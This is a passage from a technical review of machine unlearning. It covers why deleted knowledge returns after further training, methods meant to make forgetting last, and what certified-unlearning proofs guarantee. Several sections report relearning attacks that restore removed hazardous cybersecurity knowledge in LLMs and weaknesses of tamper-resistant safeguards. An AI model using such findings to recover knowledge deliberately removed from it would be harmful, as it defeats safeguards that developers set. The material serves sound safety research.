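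*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) attributes part of this loss to the similarity of requests. When batches contain similar data, deleting one makes the model partly forget the next. An edit of the usual strength is then stronger than needed and damages other knowledge. At comparable levels of forgetting, successive deletions reduce general ability much more than deleting each batch separately from the original model.

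Forgetting scores can become meaningless when a method severely erodes the model's accuracy on what it should keep. In the experiment with faces, SSD held accuracy on every deleted person at 0% in all three rounds, but accuracy on the people it was meant to keep fell from 85% to 2%. In one CLIP test, a method called LIP raised accuracy on the deleted class "tailed frog" from 0% to 74%, while accuracy on the retained classes was about 0.01%. The model had probably started to answer "tailed frog" for most pictures, so the 74% is weak evidence that it could recognise one.

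Good general performance also does not mean that deletions will last. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a method called Prompt-Free produced images of nearly the same quality after 300 deletions as after 50, but the share of deleted photographs that returned rose from 23% to 52%.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measured both forgetting and retained knowledge over four requests to delete news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the forgetting score rose from 0.56 to 1.00, but the score for retained knowledge fell by 37%. Adding a term that separates the activations of deleted text from those of other text cut the loss of retained knowledge to 3%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 over the four requests. When the added term was weakened, retained knowledge fell by 87%, more than with SimNPO alone.

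## Methods meant to make unlearning last

Each method for keeping deleted knowledge from returning is based on an idea about why it returns. If removing the supposed cause stops the return, that supports the idea, as when Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set. Many tests of these methods are harsher than ordinary use, because the later training includes some of the deleted data. They can show that one model takes longer than another to relearn that data, but not how much knowledge would return after harmless training.

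### Moving further from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that their image classifiers regained knowledge of deleted photographs because unlearning had barely moved the weights. They measured the straight-line distance between the original weights $w^\circ$ and the unlearned weights $w_u$. SCRUB and random relabelling moved the weights only slightly, and the more durable methods moved them further.

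They also tested linear mode connectivity. This means mixing the two sets of weights,

$$w(a)=(1-a)\,w^\circ+a\,w_u,$$

and testing the resulting network as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, a loss barrier separates them. A barrier separated the original from the retrained reference, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was none between the original and SCRUB's model.

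Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods to produce these properties and test whether the properties make unlearning last. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss halfway between the original model and the one being trained to create a barrier.

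On CIFAR-10, the two methods that increased distance were much more durable than earlier methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning created a larger barrier than the others but moved the weights less, and it was less durable. Distance therefore predicted durability better than barrier size did, but not consistently. Connectivity-based fine-tuning worked well on CIFAR-100, and Weight Dist Reg lost its durability on the larger ResNet-34, where the researchers had reused the settings from the smaller network.

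The most durable methods also had the lowest test accuracy. This makes the results harder to interpret, because noise damages all of a network's knowledge and training on the retain set rebuilds only part of it. With enough noise, Weight Distortion becomes retraining from scratch. Its success shows that destroying the old weights works, but not that distance itself makes unlearning last.

The two-weight model shows why moving the weights far from their original values isn't enough to make unlearning last. The original weights were (1, 2), and the lasting edit moved them a distance of 2, to (1, 0). An edit to (−1, 2) covers the same distance and also lowers the fact's output from 3 to 1. But training on the related task then returns the first weight to 1, which restores the fact in full.

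### Changing the weights that later training leaves alone

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh et al., 2026) argues that whether unlearning lasts depends on which weights it changes. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input channel. If a channel is active on the deleted text but inactive on the later training text, that training cannot change the channel's weights, so an unlearning edit to those weights should last.

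Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap, compares the edit with two maps of importance. For the weight $W_{ij}$ on input channel $j$, let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the channel's activity on forget and retain text. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the maps are

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}.$$

If $D$ contains the squared change in every weight, the measure is

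$$\text{gap}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

For example, suppose two weights both equal 1. The first weight's channel has activity 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has the reverse. Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a gap of 0.94. Changing both by 1 gives a gap of zero, even though this moves the weights farther.

Chen and colleagues compared five unlearning methods on TOFU, using Llama models with one and three billion parameters. They then trained each unlearned model for one pass on the retain set and the forget set together. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the amount of deleted text that returned. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect prediction.

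| Models compared | Weight distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All five methods | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Without Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The advantage of the alignment gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. The individual scores that Chen and colleagues publish for the same models reproduce their reported correlations for distance at each model size. For the alignment gap, however, the same scores yield a correlation of only about −0.6 at each size, or −0.3 without the researchers' own method, and rounding can't explain the difference from the reported correlations. The gap mainly separates pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that change nearly every weight slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks the latter methods only coarsely.

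Their evidence against distance is clearer. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving its weights about as far as their own method did. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Later training restored nothing because the noise had removed little, but judged by distance, this model would still count as durable. The loss barrier also failed to separate durable models from fragile ones. It was zero for all 42 one-billion-parameter models they checked that had been unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or their own method, although these models differed greatly in durability.

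Forget-Retain Pruning zeroes a small share of the weights that matter much more for forget text than for retain text. The next table shows what happened when the smaller Llama model unlearned 10% of TOFU and then trained on the retain set alone. Extraction strength is the share of an answer left after the shortest opening from which the model can correctly complete the rest. A model that needs the first 40% of the answer scores 0.6.

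| Method | Extraction after unlearning | After later training | Leakage | General ability at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| RMU | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

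Selective Pruning is an earlier method that removes whole neurons. In a comparison where the two methods moved the weights almost equally far, training on both sets raised extraction strength by 0.17 after Selective Pruning and by 0.08 after Forget-Retain Pruning. This supports the idea that the choice of weights matters, although Forget-Retain Pruning also damaged the model's general ability more.

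Results with the larger Llama model are less favourable. When the later data contained only retained examples, NPO and Forget-Retain Pruning both leaked about 0.02, averaged over three sizes of forget set. NPO kept the model's general ability at the reference's level of 0.66, whereas pruning lowered it to 0.50. Pruning had a clear advantage only when the later data included the forget set, in which case extraction strength rose by 0.08 after pruning and 0.20 after NPO. For an owner who trains only on harmless data, the benefit of pruning this model may not justify the loss of general ability.

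### Forgetting a fact after its predicted repair

Fazel and colleagues tried to predict what later training would restore and to plan the edit around it. Their method, Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU), edits the vectors of the entities that appear in deleted facts from a knowledge graph. Each forgetting step has five parts:

1. The method draws a sample of facts that later training might use. Some are retained facts about the affected entities. Others are plausible invented links, which stand in for facts the owner has yet to add.
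2. It measures how much the edit has worsened the model's score for each sampled fact. If the edit has improved a score, the error counts as zero.
3. It uses the tangent kernel to predict how training would change the entity vectors to repair those errors.
4. It scores every deleted fact with the current vectors and again with the predicted ones, then keeps whichever score shows stronger belief in the fact.
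5. It changes the current vectors to weaken that belief, taking into account how the change would alter the predicted repair.

In these models, a low score $d_f$ means that the model believes fact $f$. With $\theta$ for the current vectors, $\Delta\theta$ for the predicted repair and $t_f$ for the score at which the fact counts as forgotten, the loss for one fact is

$$\max\left(0,\;t_f-\min\{d_f(\theta),\,d_f(\theta+\Delta\theta)\}\right)^2.$$

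The loss reaches zero only if the fact is forgotten both at release and after the predicted training. Without the first condition, the loss could reach zero for a model that still contained the fact at release and lost it only during later training. A separate term keeps scores for retained facts near their original values, so there is less for later training to repair.

In the two-weight model, this approach finds the edit that lasts. Training on the related task always returns the first weight to 1, so the fact's output after that training is $1+w_2$. Changing the first weight cannot lower that output, so the edit must lower the second weight to 0. The fact's output is then 1 before and after the later training.

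KAU leaked less than GraphDPO, the better of the two existing methods tested, for all three kinds of model on both graphs. It cut leakage by 46–63% on FB15k-237 and 50–82% on CoDEx-L, and the models also ranked retained facts more accurately. On CoDEx-L with TransE, an edit took 13 seconds with KAU, compared with 73 for GraphDPO and 240 for retraining.

In a second experiment, Fazel and colleagues isolated the effect of prediction by removing it, keeping the rest of the procedure unchanged, and comparing models that had forgotten to a similar depth. Without the predicted repair, leakage was 0.025 instead of 0.011. This is good evidence that the deleted facts return partly because ordinary edits are made where later training will undo them. Confining the edit to directions that did not affect retained facts was less effective than using the predicted repair, with leakage of 0.016, probably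 because new facts can move the vectors in directions that the retained facts don't use.

KAU still leaked between 10% and 72% of the erased knowledge, depending on the graph and model. It also had rough information about the kind of later training to come, though not about which facts the owner would use. The calculation takes little compute because each score depends on only three vectors, so the same prediction would take far more compute in a language model.

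### Editing the less variable parts of an activation

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applies a similar idea to language models' internal activations. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary across the deleted text. The few directions that account for most of the variation are called dominant components. The paper found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes these, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. Changes along minor components, where activations vary less, lasted better.

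A linear approximation gives a reason. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, the share of the change that $T$ steps of later training reverse is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If training reverses 95% of the change along one component, it reverses only 26% along another with a tenth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The paper combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original directions. Some versions also used Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the gradients. Llama-3.1-8B was trained to unlearn a set of hazardous cybersecurity questions, retrained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. The table gives its accuracy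 on this test, which was 57.6% before unlearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone made little difference here. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by another 5.6 points. It also reduced the rise in accuracy during retraining from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from accuracy being higher before retraining. With both combined, general ability stayed close to the original model's.

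Accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when the dominant components were removed, and about 37% when the same number of random or moderately important components were removed instead. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from retraining on part of the forget set, and the main results include no retrained reference. Harmless data could vary along different components, so edits that survived this test might not survive training on such data.

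### Making the unlearned state less fragile

Another explanation is that unlearning leaves the weights in a fragile state, where a small change in almost any direction can bring the deleted knowledge back. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) addresses this with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. At each step, the method finds the nearby weight change that would do most to restore the deleted knowledge. It calculates the unlearning gradient at that point and applies it to the actual weights. In symbols, it seeks

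$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le r}\;L_{\text{forget}}(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has forgotten and $r$ limits the size of the change.

In a linear model this amounts to forgetting more deeply, because a given weight change has the same effect on an output whatever the current weights are. Suppose the two-weight model must keep the fact's output at or below 1 after any weight change of length 0.5. The smallest edit that achieves this lowers both weights equally, to about (−0.35, 0.65), which reduces the output to 0.29. Training on the related task then raises the output to 1.65, compared with 2 after the ordinary edit. The final output is lower, but leakage rises from 1 to 1.35. The method can improve more in a neural network, where gradients change as the weights move. Even there, the change made by later training may differ from the most damaging small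 change.

Other researchers' tests of sharpness-aware training have found limited benefits. When Fazel and colleagues added it to GraphDPO, leakage on FB15k-237 fell by about 11% with TransE but did not fall with RotatE. A variant did better when it replaced the loss based on predicted repair in KAU's procedure, with leakage of 0.015, compared with 0.025 for plain forgetting and 0.011 for KAU itself. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that the method's gains in language models were inconsistent and that it often reduced general ability. Fragility may therefore contribute to the return of unlearned knowledge, but these results don't suggest that it is the main cause.

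*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang et al., 2025) adds a penalty, based on a sample fine-tuning task, that encourages an unlearned state that fine-tuning tends not to disturb. Wang and colleagues report that a penalty based on one dataset also protected models fine-tuned on other tasks, including mathematics and sentiment analysis. In the two-weight model, requiring a zero gradient on the related task keeps the first weight at 1, which leads to the lasting edit. However, a new task usually requires some change in the weights, so a penalty that removed the gradients for every new task would prevent useful learning.

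Some methods simulate the later training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) does this for language models with a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). TAR starts with an unlearned model, repeatedly fine-tunes temporary copies of it, and adjusts the model so that the copies remain unable to recover the deleted knowledge. A separate loss term protects the model's other abilities.

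Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR did not make unlearning more durable in any of their image classifiers, whether the initial unlearning method was SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or Weight Distortion. It also took about nine hours, three times as long as training the original network. On FB15k-237, adding TAR to GraphDPO reduced leakage by about 9% with TransE but not with RotatE. These results do not establish that TAR fails on language models, for which it was designed, but they show that preparing for simulated training does not guarantee protection against actual further training.

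Image generators need protection against both deliberate attempts to restore an erased concept and harmless fine-tuning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao et al., 2025) simulates training on the erased concept. It aims to make related abilities break down if someone tries to restore the concept, so that the model cannot use them to relearn it. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li et al., 2025) also prepares for harmless fine-tuning, which is closer to an owner's ordinary update. A defence against deliberate restoration might do little to keep the concept from returning during such an update, or might damage abilities that the owner wants to improve.

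### Copying the behaviour into new weights

If traces in the old weights cause the knowledge to return, unlearning should be more durable in a new network that copies only the unlearned model's behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) tested this using distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce another network's outputs.

Researchers first trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never learned it. It came to behave like that model but still relearned the knowledge quickly. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student to imitate an unlearned model, the student resisted relearning much better. Because the old and new weights produced similar behaviour, this difference is strong evidence that the old weights had kept something that the outputs did not show.

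Starting with random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also developed a method that mixes noise into the unlearned model's weights and then trains this damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise removes more of the old structure but requires more training to restore useful abilities. In its strongest setting, on synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the method was as robust as a model retrained without the unwanted data and used 60–80% of the computation of retraining.

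That saving is modest compared with those claimed for most approximate methods. Distillation may still be useful when an owner can't identify every document the unwanted knowledge came from, because the student learns from the unlearned model's outputs and not directly from the original labels. But if some of those outputs still reveal a deleted fact, the student can learn it.

### Slower relearning

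A method can also delay the return of knowledge without removing it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones, which combines weight decay with added noise. This is meant to increase the condition number, the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions in which the weights act. Training usually lowers this number, so the mixing moves the weights back towards an untrained state.

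A high condition number slows gradient descent because the strongest direction limits the step size. If each step removes all of the error in a direction of strength 1, it removes 1% of the error in a direction of strength 0.01, where halving the error takes 69 steps. At a strength of 0.001, halving it takes about 693 steps. The error can still reach zero, as it can under any protection that works only by slowing training. An optimizer that enlarges steps in weak directions can also cancel much of the delay. Fazel and colleagues count a 2026 method by Rosati and colleagues, based on the spectrum of the weights, among those that replace simulated training with a quantity that takes less compute.

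Chen and colleagues' results show that testing with only one optimizer can make a deletion look permanent when it isn't. They took a model unlearned with RMU and trained it further on retained and deleted examples, using the same learning rate each time. Its extraction strength stayed at 0.035 with plain stochastic gradient descent but rose to 0.597 with Adagrad, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

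Longer training also changes the comparison. The next table gives each method's gain in extraction strength minus the retrained reference's gain, after training on the combined retain and forget sets with another optimizer, AdamW.

| Method | Leakage after 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

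After one pass, the NPO and pruned models had gained little more than the reference. After ten passes, their extraction strengths were 0.82 and 0.75, compared with 0.37 for the reference. The RMU model's leakage fell after the fifth pass because it had already recovered nearly everything, while the reference was still learning the deleted answers from the new training data.

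## What formal guarantees of forgetting cover once training continues

Experiments can test a remedy against only some of the datasets, optimizers and training lengths that an owner might later choose. A proof can cover all of them, as long as the owner meets its conditions. Certified unlearning comes with such a proof, but common practices in continual learning break the proof's conditions.

### Alike up to a factor and a slack

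Training involves chance, such as random starting weights or added noise, so one procedure can produce many different models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, therefore compare the probabilities of the models that two procedures produce. Let $w_u$ be the result of unlearning and $w_g$ the result of retraining without the forget set. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models,

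$$P(w_u\in\mathcal{T})\le e^{\varepsilon}P(w_g\in\mathcal{T})+\delta,\qquad P(w_g\in\mathcal{T})\le e^{\varepsilon}P(w_u\in\mathcal{T})+\delta.$$

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much more likely a result can be under one procedure than under the other, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Both inequalities must hold for every training set and every record that might be deleted. Exact unlearning satisfies them with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, as does the lasting edit in the two-weight model, which produced the same weights as the reference.

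Bringing a model's weights close to those of a model trained without an example is not enough to hide that the example was used. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which every training example has its own feature, and therefore its own weight. Training without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero. If an edit only shrinks the weight to 0.001, anyone who inspects the model can tell that the example was in the training data.

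Certified methods hide such remainders with random noise. Suppose a proof shows that the edited weights lie within a distance $\gamma$ of the retrained ones. Gaussian noise then gives a certificate if its standard deviation on each weight is

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about $9.7\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest error that the noise has to hide. Because every weight receives noise, a network with 420,000 weights moves about 6,300 times as far as that error. A certificate is therefore of little use unless the bound on the error is very tight.

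Guo and colleagues found a tight bound for linear models with a convex loss, which has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. They delete a record with one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the parameters that retraining without the record would have produced. For least-squares regression, the estimate is exact and needs no noise. For other losses, they hide the remaining error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

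Definitions can also differ in the reference model they compare the unlearned model with. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) uses a definition by Sekhari and colleagues in which the retrained model also passes through the unlearning algorithm, with an empty deletion request. If the algorithm adds noise, both models receive it. Such a certificate can hold even when the noise has made both models useless, so accuracy needs to be measured separately.

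### Why the closeness survives later training

Suppose the owner trains the released model further. Let $z$ stand for everything else that affects the result: the new data, their order, the settings and any random choices. Training turns a starting model $w$ into $g(w,z)$. Let $E$ be the set of final models that give the deleted fact when asked. For any fixed $z$, the starting models that end up in $E$ form a set $\mathcal{T}_z$, which is one of the sets that the definition covers. Therefore

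$$P(g(w_u,z)\in E)=P(w_u\in\mathcal{T}_z)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(w_g\in\mathcal{T}_z)+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}P(g(w_g,z)\in E)+\delta.$$

If $z$ has the same distribution for both models and does not otherwise depend on which one the owner starts from, averaging over $z$ preserves the inequality. Swapping the two models gives the other inequality. Researchers in differential privacy call this argument post-processing. It holds however long the training runs, whichever optimizer is used, and however closely the new data resemble the deleted fact.

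With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.00001$ again, if the retrained model would regain a fact with probability 0.10, the certified model regains it with probability at most $1.65\times0.10+0.00001$, or about 0.165. The table gives the limit for other cases and for a weaker certificate with the same $\delta$. Where the first inequality gives a weak limit, the second gives a better one when applied to the chance of *not* regaining the fact.

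| Probability that the retrained model gives the fact | Limit for the certified model, ε = 0.5 | Limit for the certified model, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.995 |

The guarantee is strongest for facts that a retrained model would never produce, such as the name of an invented author. A certificate with $\varepsilon=3$ rules out very little for facts that a retrained model can sometimes guess.

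The same limits apply to average scores, so they also bound leakage. Suppose the retrained model averages 10% on the forget set both before and after the later training. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the certified model must then average between 6.1% and 16.5% both times, so its leakage cannot exceed about 10 points. These averages are taken over all the randomness in the procedure, and a particular released model can leak more.

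### Saved material that breaks the condition

The proof lets the forgotten data influence later training only through the released model. Continual learning often gives them another route:

- A replay buffer stores examples from earlier tasks, and the owner mixes them into later training to prevent forgetting. If the buffer still holds deleted examples, the model learns them again.
- An earlier checkpoint can serve as a teacher for the new model. If it dates from before the deletion, it can pass on what it knows about the deleted data.
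- Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients. If the owner resumes training with the old averages, the first steps partly follow gradients from deleted examples.
- Some owners generate synthetic training data with the original model. Those data can restate deleted content, even if nobody copied a deleted record into them.

Retained examples don't break the condition, because the definition holds them fixed for both models. But if the owner used the original model to choose which of them to keep, that choice can carry information about the deleted examples. To restore the guarantee, the owner can discard the saved material or rebuild it without the forget set, or the certificate can cover the model and the saved material together.

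Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, proved that hidden saved material can eventually reveal a deleted record even if every release meets the definition. Suppose a service secretly keeps one deleted yes-or-no fact. Each model it releases gives the right answer with probability 0.62, while a retrained model would be right half the time. Each release is within the limits for $\varepsilon=0.5$, but someone who collects 101 releases and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time.

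This accumulation cannot happen if the owner publishes one noised model, discards everything else that depends on the deleted record, and trains all later models from that one. The original $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ then cover the whole series of later models, because training them only post-processes the published model.

Chourasia and Shah also show that deleted data can be exposed when people's deletion requests depend on what the original model revealed. In one example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a database, which contains −2, 2 and either −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The new sum is 2 if the third number was −1 and −2 if it was 1, so it reveals a deleted number despite exact retraining. Later training could have the same problem if the new data include people's responses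 to the original model's answers.

Their remedy is to run a few steps of noisy gradient descent on the remaining data after each deletion. This method keeps no hidden state and also protects the privacy of the remaining records. The proofs require a smooth loss with a bounded slope and, if the loss is not convex, bounded values as well.

### Likeness to a retrained model is not ignorance

A certified model may still learn or infer the deleted fact, because a model retrained without it may also do so. In the experiments on knowledge graphs and images, retrained reference models regained some deleted facts and classes.

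Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used language models to judge whether another model could still infer an unlearned fact from related real-world facts. Current methods were often much less effective under this stricter test than standard evaluations had suggested. But a model retrained without the fact could also fail the test, so a failure does not show that the unlearning method caused it.

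Knowledge can also come back without any training. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out that language models can learn from the text of a prompt, so a user can supply unlearned knowledge there and the model can act on it. They conclude that even exact unlearning cannot prevent impermissible uses of a model, and that developers will also need to filter content. Certified unlearning is better suited to removing the influence of a person's records than to making a model incapable of a dangerous task.

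### What a test at release can miss

A certificate covers every set of models, including the set of models that would regain a fact after 1,000 more training steps. A test at release covers only a few sets, such as the models that currently fail certain questions, so two models can both pass and still respond differently to later training. For example, GraphDPO's edited model and its retrained reference ranked deleted facts about equally low, but their rankings diverged after the same later training.

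Tests cannot confirm a certificate of unlearning, because the definition concerns probabilities over many runs. Telling a recovery probability of 0.10 from one of 0.165 would take several hundred runs each of unlearning and retraining, and would check only one fact under one kind of later training. Confidence in the certificate therefore has to come from the proof and its assumptions.

### The order of earlier training matters

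Most unlearning methods for large language models come with no formal guarantee of forgetting. Many, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, use only gradients from the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call these methods local and argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that no local method can reliably match a retrained model if the original model was trained in stages, because the result of unlearning depends on the order of those stages.

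Their theorem concerns a linear model with more weights than it needs. One copy trains on dataset A and then on B, and another trains on B and then on A, with each stage pulling the weights towards the previous ones. The copies end with slightly different weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget examples, whose features form the matrix $X$. At each step, the correct answers contribute equally to both copies and cancel when one subtracts them. The difference $\Delta_t$ between the weights after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ is therefore

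$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0.$$

The difference between the two copies grows by a constant factor at every step in directions that the forget examples use. With a factor of 1.1, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The copies' predictions on a sufficiently large test set also move apart exponentially, so eventually they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

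This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural end, so each copy also moves ever further from any fixed target. The theorem rules out a single large number of steps that works for both histories, but not a good stopping point for each history separately. An engineer would need to know the history or have the retrained model to find that point. The argument also requires both histories to share one retrained target, which isn't guaranteed because the result of retraining in stages can depend on their order.

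The language-model experiments meet that last requirement. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, the invented authors in TOFU, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the others in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would be the same for all four versions. Each version then unlearned the refusals for one pass. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusals fell, so a higher number means more forgetting.

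| Model and method | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning achieved least when it came straight after the refusal stage (Yu and colleagues mention one exception, but their scores show two). Many tests with invented facts use this order, deleting the facts as soon as the model has learned them. Their results may not carry over to a model that has trained on other things between learning the facts and deleting them.

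The order also affected other abilities. With gradient ascent on Llama 2 13B, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by 24 points between the best and worst orders. Yu and colleagues did not set out to find which version came closest to retraining, so these figures show that the outcomes differ, but not how far each one is from the result of retraining.

Some of the variation could come from differences already visible before unlearning. But in two of the Llama models, versions with nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the retained material still diverged once unlearning began. Testing only their answers would not have revealed the difference that determined how they responded to the same further training.

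Training order affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppressed another. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two versions of an unsafe answer to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, in six orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one version. Only that version became less likely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two. The experiment is small, but it fits the earlier finding that an edit can suppress a phrase without removing the content.

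This result does not cover certified methods, because they use more than forget-set gradients. Guo and colleagues' Newton step, for instance, uses the curvature of the loss on the retained data.

### A certificate for models that learn task by task

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, claim to give the first theory of certified unlearning for continual learning. In their setting, a model learns tasks one after another, and its owner may have to delete some of them at any time. The reference model learns only the remaining tasks, in the same order, so it receives the same later training.

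For each new task, the procedure minimises

$$\text{average loss on the new task}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_{\text{previous}}\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old weights hold the new ones back. The proof assumes that training stays within a limited region around the starting weights, that each task has a best solution there, and that the loss has a slope of at most $L$ and a curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere in it. It also requires $\lambda$ to be positive and greater than $-\mu$. If nobody edits the model after a deletion request, its distance from the retrained model is at most

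$$\gamma=\frac{L}{\lambda}\sum_{s}\rho^{m_s},\qquad \rho=\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda},$$

where the sum covers the deleted tasks and $m_s$ is the number of retained tasks learned since task $s$.

Learning a task moves the weights by at most $L/\lambda$, so omitting it changes them by at most that much. Each later task then multiplies the difference by at most $\rho$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.25$, $\rho$ is 0.8, and ten later tasks shrink this bound to 11% of its original size. But the loss of a neural network can curve downwards in some directions, which makes $\mu$ negative. With $\mu=-0.2$, $\rho$ is 1.25, and the bound grows ninefold over ten tasks. The theory allows this case, but the guarantee then requires more noise with every task.

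The dilemma in the title is how large to make $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the model more strongly towards its old weights, which protects earlier tasks but can also preserve the influence of a deleted one. In the example with $\mu=0.25$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 raises $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.94.

A shrinking distance between the edited and reference weights does not by itself prevent a return. In the two-weight model, that distance also shrank while the fact came back. The guarantee comes from the noise. The simplest method in the paper makes no edit and adds enough noise to hide $\gamma$. A second method corrects the weights before adding noise. It stores how much each task moved the weights and how the loss curved, then uses these records to estimate and reverse the deleted task's remaining effect.

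Hu, Duan and Zhang tested both on CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a small classifier of 419,684 weights on top of it. The table gives the distance from the retrained model before any noise is added, and the computing resources used by the whole run.

| Method | Distance from retraining | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 951 | 932 |
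| No edit | 0.084 | 261 | 974 |
| Correction, simplified curvature | 0.009 | 284 | 1,130 |
| Correction, fuller curvature | 0.009 | 269 | 5,679 |
| Fuller curvature, old records discarded | 0.046 | 265 | 2,232 |

The calculated bounds were about two to six times the actual distances. After the researchers added noise based on those bounds, the corrected models were still nearly as accurate as retrained ones. With the fuller curvature, deleting the same tasks in a less orderly sequence roughly doubled the final error. The certificate covers only the small classifier, not anything the pretrained network learned from similar images.

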